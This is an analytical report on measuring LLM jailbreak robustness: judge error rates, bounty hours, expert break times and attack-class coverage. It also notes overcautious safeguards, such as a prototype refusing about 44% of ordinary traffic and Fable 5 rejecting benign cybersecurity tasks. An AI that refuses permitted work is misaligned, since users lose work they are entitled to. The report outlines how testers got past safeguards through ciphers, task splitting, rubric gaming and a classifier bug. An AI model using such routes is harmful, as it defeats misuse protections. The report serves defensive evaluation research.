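| Area | Real jailbreaks missed | 95% confidence interval | Expected score if a jailbreak always works | Real success rate needed to score 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 of 60 (33%) | 23–46% | 67% | Out of reach |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (27%) | 17–40% | 73% | Out of reach |
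| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (23%) | 13–37% | 77% | 97% |
| Chemistry | 8 of 42 (19%) | 10–33% | 81% | 92% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11%) | 5–24% | 89% | 85% |

These figures are rough because the samples are small. If the true miss rate in biology were 23%, the low end of the interval, a jailbreak that always works would score 77% and usually pass.

"Out of reach" also can't be literally true, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and many in explosives on other models. Luck could explain some of them. If the judge missed each biology success independently with a probability of one third, a jailbreak that always works would still reach 54 of 72 about 8% of the time. But at that rate, ten passes would require about 120 biology jailbreaks that always work. More likely, the judge's error rate differs between variants and is low for variants that produce long,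 explicit answers.

The way FAR.AI chose the 600 attempts is another reason for caution. It drew 400 of them from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split about evenly between answers the judge had accepted and answers it had rejected. Of the 194 accepted answers, 188 were real jailbreaks, as were 58 of the 206 rejected ones. In an ordinary run, the judge may reject far more answers than it accepts, which would increase the share of real jailbreaks it misses. If it accepted only one answer in four and its error rate within each group stayed the same, it would miss about 47% of all real jailbreaks instead of 23.6%.

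### Whether the errors change the ranking

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but argue that this does not affect comparisons between models because the error rates are similar. The judge missed 24.7% of the real jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3, which supports their argument for those two models. They have no such figure for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the review found no real jailbreaks in the other 200 attempts, a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judge therefore probably did not miss many successes against these two models, although a random sample can easily leave out a rare variant that works.

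They add that any universal jailbreak in such dangerous areas is a reason to improve the safeguards. This is a good reply when at least one has been found, but a judge that misses successes can also produce a false zero. Such misses may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers' filters probably matter more, because the judge missed almost as many real jailbreaks in explosives, where both models had universal jailbreaks.

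When models have closer attack success rates, the choice of judge can change their ranking. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had language models from five companies judge the same 6,840 answers, which came from three Claude models and had all been flagged as successes by an automated scorer. The most lenient judge called 66.5% of the answers harmful, and the strictest called 20.0% harmful. Franco counted an attempt as a jailbreak if at least four judges called the answer harmful, and also reported success rates under other rules.

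| Votes needed | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Claude Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 is the weakest model when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest when the rule requires three or more. Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so these figures do not compare the models fairly, but they do show that a stricter reading of the same answers can reverse a ranking. FAR.AI's gap between zero and hundreds is too wide for such a reversal to be a serious worry. A panel like Franco's could remove false positives, but it would not solve FAR.AI's main problem of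 missed jailbreaks, because it reviews only the answers that the first scorer flagged.

Success rates also depend on how the tester counts attempts that get no answer. Under the strongest attack in Franco's test, the success rate was 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. But Fable 5 returned empty responses much more often, and among answered attempts the rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Counting empty responses as failed attacks is the right choice for measuring how well the deployed system holds up, since the attacker got nothing. The rates among answered attempts are more useful for estimating how often attacks would succeed if an attacker found a way to make Fable 5 respond more often.

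### Whether a jailbroken answer is accurate

Like the judge, FAR.AI's human labellers did not check whether answers were correct. They were not specialists in the subjects and judged technical answers only on whether they were specific enough for an expert to assess. A jailbreak could therefore count as a success even if the detailed answers it produced were wrong.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to measure how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy. They used instructions or further training to make models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology. For one model, they instead reworded mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered its existing safeguards. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's accuracy. The jailbreak tax is the share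 of the original accuracy lost. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, but when jailbroken is right on 60% of the questions it answers, the tax is 25%.

The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. One attack, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics by 91%, from about 94% to about 8%. Jailbreaks that got past the safeguards equally often could have very different taxes, so a high success rate did not show that the answers were useful. The tax was about as high for the largest Llama model as for the smaller ones.

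A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. To avoid understating what an attacker could obtain, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Most of the Opus loss came from the set about planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%.

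In the newer research that Timm and colleagues cite, the jailbreak tax (the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken) has so far shrunk but not disappeared. The remaining loss may not matter to an attacker. Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting was more accurate when jailbroken than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak, on all five sets of questions.

The two teams may disagree about stronger models partly because they tested different attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguise text with ciphers, and found that stronger models decoded ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Nikolić and colleagues tested no ciphers, and their highest taxes came from attacks that rewrite the prompt. If rewriting changes or obscures the question, even a much better model can't recover what the attacker meant to ask. This is only a possible explanation, since Nikolić and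 colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question intact.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making answers worse. The evidence is fairly strong for single questions. One automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. Under this attack, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only about 2% of its accuracy. But the researchers work at Anthropic, tested only Claude models, and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

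The evidence is weaker for long tasks. In a preliminary test on 30 biology tasks that required many steps and tool use, nine jailbreaks reduced the score of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. A better-adapted attack might have reduced it less. FAR.AI's count could therefore include jailbreaks that work well for single questions but are much less useful for a whole project.

### When two jailbreaks are the same attack

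An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, regardless of how many similar ones exist, but the developer has to repair the weaknesses behind all of them. Hundreds of successful variants may exploit only a few weaknesses.

Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two variants with the Jaccard index, which is the number of primitives the two share divided by the number of distinct primitives in the pair. The index is 0 if the variants share no primitives and 1 if they consist of the same ones. They leave out any primitive that appears in every variant because it can't distinguish between them. If two variants have three primitives each and share two, the pair contains four distinct primitives, and the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

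The effective number of distinct attacks uses these overlaps to discount near-duplicates:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *w*<sub>*v*</sub>)² / Σ<sub>*u*,*v*</sub> *w*<sub>*u*</sub> *w*<sub>*v*</sub> *ρ*<sub>*uv*</sub>

Here *w*<sub>*v*</sub> is the weight of variant *v*, an estimate of how likely it is to pass the tests for a universal jailbreak, and *ρ*<sub>*uv*</sub> is the overlap between variants *u* and *v*. The sum in the denominator includes each variant paired with itself, for which the overlap is 1. For two variants with equal weights and an overlap of 0.5, the effective number is 2² / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 1.33. It would be 2 if the variants had no overlap and 1 if they were identical.

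The discount becomes very large as the number of variants grows. For *n* equally successful variants with an average overlap *r*, the formula simplifies to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). At an overlap of 0.5, ten variants count as 1.8 attacks and a hundred count as 1.98, and the total never reaches two however many are added. The expert found 385 variants on Grok 4.5. Even at an average overlap of 0.1, that many would count as just under ten attacks.

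FAR.AI uses this discount when it estimates an attacker's cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In the example with two variants, the discount raises the estimate by half. The increase is questionable because FAR.AI assumes that the attacker tries variants in random order, which makes ten near-identical successes among 1,000 variants as easy to find as ten unrelated ones. The effective number is more informative about repairs, since a developer might remove all ten similar jailbreaks by fixing one weakness.

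Even for that purpose, it is only a rough guide. It weights every primitive equally, so sharing a decisive core strategy counts no more than sharing a minor augmentation. It also depends on how finely the tester has divided the primitives. Suppose two variants use the same persona but different core strategies and encodings. They share one of five primitives, and the effective number is 1.67. If the tester treats the two encodings as one primitive, the variants share two of four, and the number falls to 1.33, although neither the attacks nor the safeguard has changed.

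### Splitting and merging classes

Lists of named jailbreaks have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues count the automated attack, which reduces accuracy only slightly, as one of their 28 jailbreaks, although a single run of it produced 135 different strings. Counting each string separately would have raised the total to 162 and lowered the average loss of accuracy for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting from 7.7% to about 3%. A tester who grouped the jailbreaks more coarsely could treat the 19 that use ciphers as a single class.

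Counts of attack classes are even more sensitive to such choices because there are so few classes. Xu and colleagues sort 34 published attacks into their seven classes, the largest with nine attacks and the smallest with one. The table shows how many classes a safeguard would fully block under different groupings if it stopped all of these attacks except the three that exploit a particular model's blind spots, such as its handling of ciphers or less common languages.

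| How the tester groups the 34 attacks | Classes | Fully blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' seven classes | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Blind-spot attacks split into three classes | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Blind-spot attacks merged with small reorderings of text | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Attacks guided by scores or gradients split into nine classes | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Every attack in its own class | 34 | 31 | 91% |

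All five groupings are defensible. Ciphers and translation work differently enough to be separate classes, but ciphers and reordered text could reasonably be grouped together because both disguise the surface of a request. However, a developer that chose the grouping after seeing the results could raise the share of classes blocked from 67% to 93% without improving the safeguard, by merging the classes that got through and splitting the ones it blocked. That share is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester fixes the list of classes before the test and publishes it.

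## Searching with human red-teamers, and what their hours show

When a safeguard blocks an attack, a human red-teamer can reword the request, switch techniques or combine two that each partly worked, which a fixed set of attacks can't do. Developers therefore also pay people to look for universal jailbreaks, and report the hours spent and what was found. Most of these results are total hours searched, such as 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute reports how long its own experts took to find one.

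### How a bounty works

Anthropic ran its first bounty for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people for reporting security flaws. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. The group included university professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Only about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

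The organisers explained how the safeguards were built and gave everyone the same ten weapons questions. Participants submitted one report per jailbreak, with the model's answers. Full success meant getting all ten questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Partial successes also earned money, since the reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

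Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into short blocks of time and counting those in which each participant was active. They calibrated the result against surveys, for which participants received $50 each regardless of the hours they reported. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary reflects the low end of that range, although the team warns that self-reported hours may have inflated the entire estimate.

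### Anthropic's results from 2025 to 2026

None of the 113 reports in the first bounty answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined.

The best reports succeeded mostly by exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded questions until they looked harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored rubric points by volume. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the bounty's results overstated how much harmful help got through.

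One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. Excluding it was reasonable in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the error.

The main reason for caution is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues also built an improved version for the same field, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, and it did better than the prototype when they replayed a sample of the participants' prompts. But nobody in the bounty had attacked this version directly, so the 4,720 hours are weak evidence of how long it would have withstood attack.

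In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack its classifiers in an online demonstration, and participants eventually got past them. The demonstration used a different system from the first bounty, so the two results do not conflict.

Cunningham and colleagues then used bounties to compare four later systems, from the older pair of input and output classifiers to the final version with a linear probe. Participants now had eight questions, and the maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. The table gives the results under the same half-detail standard.

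| System | Model protected | Requests by red-teamers | Attacks that answered at least six questions | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
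| Final version with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The older pair had the same basic design as the prototype that withstood the first bounty, but its refusal rate was about 600 times lower, and participants found four universal jailbreaks. The rewards, the questions and the protected model had also changed, so the lower refusal rate may not fully explain the different result. Still, a developer that reports how long a safeguard withstood attack should also report its refusal rate.

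Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final version is the most robust of the four because it had the lowest rate of serious finds per request. The counts are too small to establish this. If participants found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as in the older pair, 198,000 requests would produce 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. The final version had one serious find, but if it were as weak as the two-stage system, it would still have had one or none about 48% of the time.

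Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, supplied sample questions with their rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail now raised the reward by 5%, whereas the first bounty paid nothing extra for more than half that detail. These changes should have made the search more effective, which counts in favour of the newer systems, but the new questions may have been harder or easier to get answered.

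### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute uses the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak as a measure of robustness. In his talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes, but the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Among the latest models at the time, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours, depending on the developer. The team had broken every model it tested.

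The team got the ten-minute result with a public attack it already knew, so part of the increase may reflect the difference between looking up an attack and having to develop one. A developer could in principle raise this measure sharply by blocking the attacks that testers try first. But Davies attributes the progress mainly to separate classifiers and additional training for robustness, and he calls time a "pretty rough metric".

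He also doubts that greater capability alone makes models much harder to jailbreak. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were only slightly more robust. The institute put the R squared between capability and robustness at 0.097, so differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A developer that wants a robust model probably has to work on safeguards specifically.

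Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. A team with the skills and tools of six months earlier might have needed much longer than seven hours to break the second model, or failed. The measured increase may therefore understate how much the safeguards improved, but it is the more relevant figure for a developer because future attackers will also have better tools.

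OpenAI has also used the institute's testers. Davies says his team found several attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reported them and helped fix them. He gives no times for these models, so nobody can compare them with Anthropic's systems on this measure.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic arranged a larger set of tests focused on its safeguards against computer intrusion. The model's *System Card* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak in this area as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Most testers had to get the model to complete tasks, some with many steps, so these tests were closer to a real misuse attempt than the earlier lists of questions. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so when a tester failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability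 in the model.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another method | Several jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
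| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one task | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's cyber safeguards, launch version | A few hours, then about two more days | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The institute made the most progress. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, their extended version sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

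The institute explicitly warns against comparing these two days with the seven hours in Davies's talk and concluding that safeguards had improved again. Its team had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so the effort does not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models. The two tests also covered different areas of misuse and had different standards for success.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), responding to an order prompted by a reported narrow jailbreak. The company said that testers had spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually. The total is hard to interpret because the system card gives hours or days for only some of the tests, and the largest figure, the public bounty's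 1,000 hours, comes from attacks on Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards were similar but not identical to that model's, because each model needs its own probe.

Anthropic lists several other limits of the two bounties. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated red-teamer could go back in this way, and had up to 400 turns per attempt. It completed 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. A human expert may well do better than this program, but the comparison between models is still informative because all three faced the same attacker.

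As with the 2025 prototype, some of the robustness came from refusing harmless work. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM security researcher who complained that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. The model returned after the suspension with a new filter that, according to The Decoder, rejected harmless programming tasks more often. The version available from July therefore differed from the one testers had attacked before launch.

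### Later tests and disputed successes

Tests of the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, show that results can depend heavily on what counts as a success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing it, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. In one of them, Anthropic's policy allowed the work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these ten sessions ended with a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but only after a second, less capable model had supplied essential parts.

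Anthropic does not treat any of these attacks as a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with its definition, because the attacks were specific to their tasks and needed a lot of manual work. But an attacker cares about the finished exploit and can use as many models as they like, so it matters whether the weaker model could have done the same without Fable 5.1's help. Anthropic expects that it could, but doesn't report a test. Running the weaker model alone on the same four tasks would have been a simple one.

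Developers also judge jailbreak claims made outside their programmes. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and found that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but a developer has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders can rarely check it because publishing the evidence could spread harmful information.

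Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have been drafting a common framework for jailbreaks that includes a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". Anthropic also planned another HackerOne programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, according to Quartz (2026). If other developers used the same definition in their own bounties, their results would be easier to compare.

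### Why measure effort at all

Measuring human testers' effort has a major advantage over counting blocked attacks, because the testers adapt. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after further adversarial testing revealed the reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks, which worked on a system that had already done well in automated tests. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may fit their safeguards to a limited set of cases. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. A test of the classifier alone would miss these bugs, but people attacking the whole product can come across them, as they did in the first bounty.

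Measuring effort also better reflects what safeguards can realistically achieve. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 very hard to produce and to detect successful attacks quickly, but it does not claim that the model is impossible to jailbreak. It expects the cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, a level of resistance naturally measured in hours of expert work. A safeguard that holds for a week could stop an impatient amateur but barely delay a well-funded group.

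A successful search is also much easier to interpret than a failed one. If one person finds a universal jailbreak in 27 hours, that person needs at most 27 hours to break the safeguard. If red-teamers search for 1,000 hours without finding one, the conclusion depends on who they were and how they spent the time.

### What an hour measures

Red-teamers as a group can spend far more hours per universal jailbreak than the people who find one spend on it. The finders of the four universal jailbreaks against the older pair of classifiers reported spending 27 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues do not give the total hours for that test, but they estimate that the 198,000 requests in the test of the final version took 1,736 hours, or about 114 requests per hour. At that pace, the 695,000 requests against the older pair would have taken about 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours per universal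 jailbreak.

Both figures are correct, but the 1,500 hours include the time of everyone who failed, while the 27 hours include only the time of people who succeeded. The 27-hour figure is closer to the institute's measure, and totals such as "thousands of hours" are on the scale of the 1,500-hour figure. A safeguard that survives 1,736 hours in a bounty is therefore not 250 times as strong as one that the institute's experts broke in seven hours.

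A bounty can accumulate thousands of hours even if few participants work long enough to develop an attack that takes 100 hours. The only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took its finder that long. In the first bounty, the 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, assuming they accounted for nearly all of the time, though some will have worked much longer.

Skill probably matters even more. No participant in the bounty for the two-stage system found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 requests, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak can miss weaknesses that better attackers would find. Without the footnote, Anthropic's table of results would suggest that the system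 had held.

Better access can help red-teamers get more done in an hour. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty probably saved some time because they had a description of the safeguards and feedback on answers. Government testers have had more help. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had given them early safeguards, data about the classifiers and internal security information, and that their findings led it to change its defences. Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, before release. Testing after release can still find problems, but by then attackers may be looking for the same ones.

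Incentives determine who takes part and when they stop. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour. Most people who can break a well-guarded model could earn more elsewhere, and those who fail may earn nothing. The private bounty for Fable 5 proved so difficult that Anthropic switched to hourly pay to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay also gives them a reason to pursue difficult ideas that may fail.

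Testers may also keep a jailbreak to themselves. Reporting it brings a single payment and lets the developer fix the weakness, so a tester who expects a better-paid bounty later, or has another buyer, has a reason not to report it. Higher rewards for jailbreaks that get every question answered reduce that incentive but cannot remove it. No bounty can measure how often this happens, because its organizers cannot distinguish testers who withhold a jailbreak from those who never found one.

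Account bans, by contrast, can slow attackers down. In Anthropic's bounties, people could continue after the classifiers had blocked them many times, and Cunningham and colleagues counted requests only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused. An ordinary customer with such a record might lose the account and have to start again with another. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Someone who needed 27 hours in a bounty might therefore need much longer against the public service, unless they could first develop the attack on a less closely monitored model.

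## Measuring how many known attack classes a safeguard blocks

Testing a safeguard on known attack classes is cheaper than having human red-teamers search for attacks, and easier to repeat, since nobody can repeat a human search exactly. The tester runs examples of each class against the safeguard and records the block rate, the share of attempts that obtain no harmful answer. A coverage measure combines these rates into one figure, but different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

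### Three measures of coverage

Suppose a safeguard blocks a share *b*<sub>*i*</sub> of the attempts in each class *i* on a list of *n* attack classes. The simplest measure is the share of classes blocked, but it needs a threshold, such as a 95% block rate, above which a class counts as blocked. The weighted average block rate counts each class in proportion to the probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub> that an attacker uses it. The worst-class block rate is the lowest rate on the list. The table applies all three measures to a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts in each of 19 classes and 20% in one other class.

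| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of classes blocked | Classes with *b*<sub>*i*</sub> of at least 95%, divided by *n* | 19/20 = 95% |
| Weighted average, all classes equally likely | Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> *b*<sub>*i*</sub> | (19 × 99% + 20%) / 20 = 95% |
| Worst class | Lowest *b*<sub>*i*</sub> | 20% |

An attacker who picks the twentieth class succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which class is weak and tries each of the 20 once has an 83% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A safeguard that blocked 95% of attacks in every class would have the same average block rate, but attacks from any one class would succeed only 5% of the time.

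The weighted average is the right measure for predicting how many attacks will get through, provided the weights are right. If only 1% of attacks belong to the twentieth class, the average is 98%. If half do, it is about 60%. The weights depend on which attacks people choose, and attackers may all switch to the weak class once they learn of it. The average would then equal the worst-class rate, which is the lowest it can be under any weights. A developer that cannot estimate the weights can therefore report the worst-class rate as a lower bound on the average for the classes on its list.

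The worst-class rate can make a safeguard look weaker than it is. If a safeguard truly blocked 95% of attempts in each of 20 classes and the tester ran 50 attempts per class, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 88% by chance. A tester can correct for this by testing the worst class again with new prompts.

Xu and colleagues provide a real case similar to the 20-class example. They used Security Cube, their framework for testing attacks, defences and judges, to measure how well five defences stopped 13 attacks on two open models. The table shows the three measures, calculated with equal weights, for their Mistral-7B results.

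| Defence | How it works | Attacks blocked at 95% or more | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Reads the model's internal state | 11 of 13 | 88% | 20% |
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model | 1 of 13 | 71% | 23% |
| LlamaGuard | Classifies the prompt | 5 of 13 | 69% | 21% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the answer | 1 of 13 | 45% | 2% |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety text to the system prompt | 0 of 13 | 31% | 0% |

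Hidden State Guard does much better on the first two measures, but it does no better than CircuitBreaker or LlamaGuard against a well-chosen attack. Hidden State Guard did worst against an attack that uses other languages, LlamaGuard against a multi-turn attack, and CircuitBreaker against one that splits the request into parts.

These block rates are relative reductions, so they also depend on how well each attack worked without the defence. Hidden State Guard cut the success rate of the other-language attack by a fifth, from 48% to about 38%, and that of the multi-turn attack by about a third, from 76% to about 52%. An attacker would still prefer the multi-turn attack because it succeeds more often. Testers should therefore report the remaining success rate as well as the reduction.

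### How testers build the lists

Most lists start from published attacks, which the tester sorts by mechanism. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, devoted version 0.7 of its jailbreak work to this sorting. That version presents a taxonomy and a method but does not score any models. MLCommons criticises earlier tests for using informal collections of attacks and grouping them by outcome. In its taxonomy, every attack belongs to exactly one lowest-level category, and the same kind of rule divides the categories at each level. Testers then write several variants per category and document how they chose them.

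MLCommons also recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each class, because an overall error rate can hide classes that the judge often gets wrong. If a judge fails to recognise harmful answers in an encoded format, for example, the tester will record that class as well blocked when it isn't.

A careful taxonomy makes coverage figures easier to reproduce, but it can include only documented mechanisms. The MLCommons taxonomy also covers only single-prompt attacks, so a system could block every category in it and still be vulnerable to attacks that span several turns. Like the scheme from Xu and colleagues, it gives each attack only one label, even if the attack combines mechanisms.

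Some categories have very few examples. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) extended an older list to 15 patterns. Role-play accounted for 112 of the 272 labels in its data, and two patterns had no examples. A tester who pools such a collection gives role-play a weight of 41%, whether or not real attackers use it that often.

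### Three benchmarks compared

Version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons measures a model's "resilience gap", which is how far its score on harmful prompts falls when jailbreaks are applied to them. The score is the share of answers that do not violate the rules, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of three Claude models, instead reports how often each family of attacks succeeds. Security Cube reports success rates for individual attacks.

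| | MLCommons, version 0.5 | Franco | Xu and colleagues, Security Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 39 text models and five that also accept images | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Ten models, and five defences on two models |
| Attacks | Several families; details confidential | Four families, two of them for Fable 5.1 | 13 attacks from seven classes |
| Harmful requests | 1,200 text prompts in 12 categories | 7,826 intents in 55 subcategories | HarmBench, a public test set |
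| Judging | One language model | Five language models, of which four must agree | Compares four automated judges |
| Main result | Average fall of 19.81% for text models; 35 of 39 received lower grades | The strongest family succeeded on 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8% of intents | Average success rate of 17% to 62%, depending on the model |

The results are not comparable across the three columns because the models, attacks and judges all differ. Each design can also obscure, in a different way, an attack class that the safeguard blocks poorly.

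The resilience gap is an average over attacks that, according to MLCommons, varied widely in effectiveness. It also depends on how safe the model is without an attack. A model that falls from 50% to 45% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 85%, even though it is much less safe under attack.

Judge errors also distort the gap. MLCommons reports a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7% for its judge. If these are shares of the truly harmful and truly harmless answers, respectively, a perfectly safe model would score about 70%. If the rates are also the same with and without jailbreaks, the measured gap is about 53% of the real one, and an average fall of 19.8 points would correspond to a real fall of about 37 points. MLCommons considers these error rates too high for important decisions.

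Franco's study implicitly weights each attack class by its number of attempts. About 70% of the attempts against Opus 4.8 used fixed disguises such as encodings, which almost never worked. The table shows how the summary for that model changes with the weighting.

| Summary for Claude Opus 4.8 | Success rate | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts pooled | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Four families weighted equally | 4.8% | 95.2% |
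| Worst family (adaptive tree search) | 8.5% | 91.5% |

The attacker's best family thus succeeds at more than four times the pooled rate. Even that family's rate is an average over subjects. On Fable 5.1, no family succeeded on more than 8.8% of all intents, but the two families together succeeded on 45.6% of attempts in one subcategory, psychological manipulation. To find the weakest point, a developer has to measure the success rate for each combination of attack class and area of misuse.

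A safeguard can also lose coverage between versions. Persuasion in a single prompt succeeded on 0.42% of intents against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The attacker model also changed between the two rounds, which may explain part of the increase. Franco doubts that it explains all of it, partly because Fable 5.1 did better on child safety against the same attacker. Fable 5.1 was never tested against the fixed disguises, so its block rate for that class is unknown and can't be assumed to match Fable 5's.

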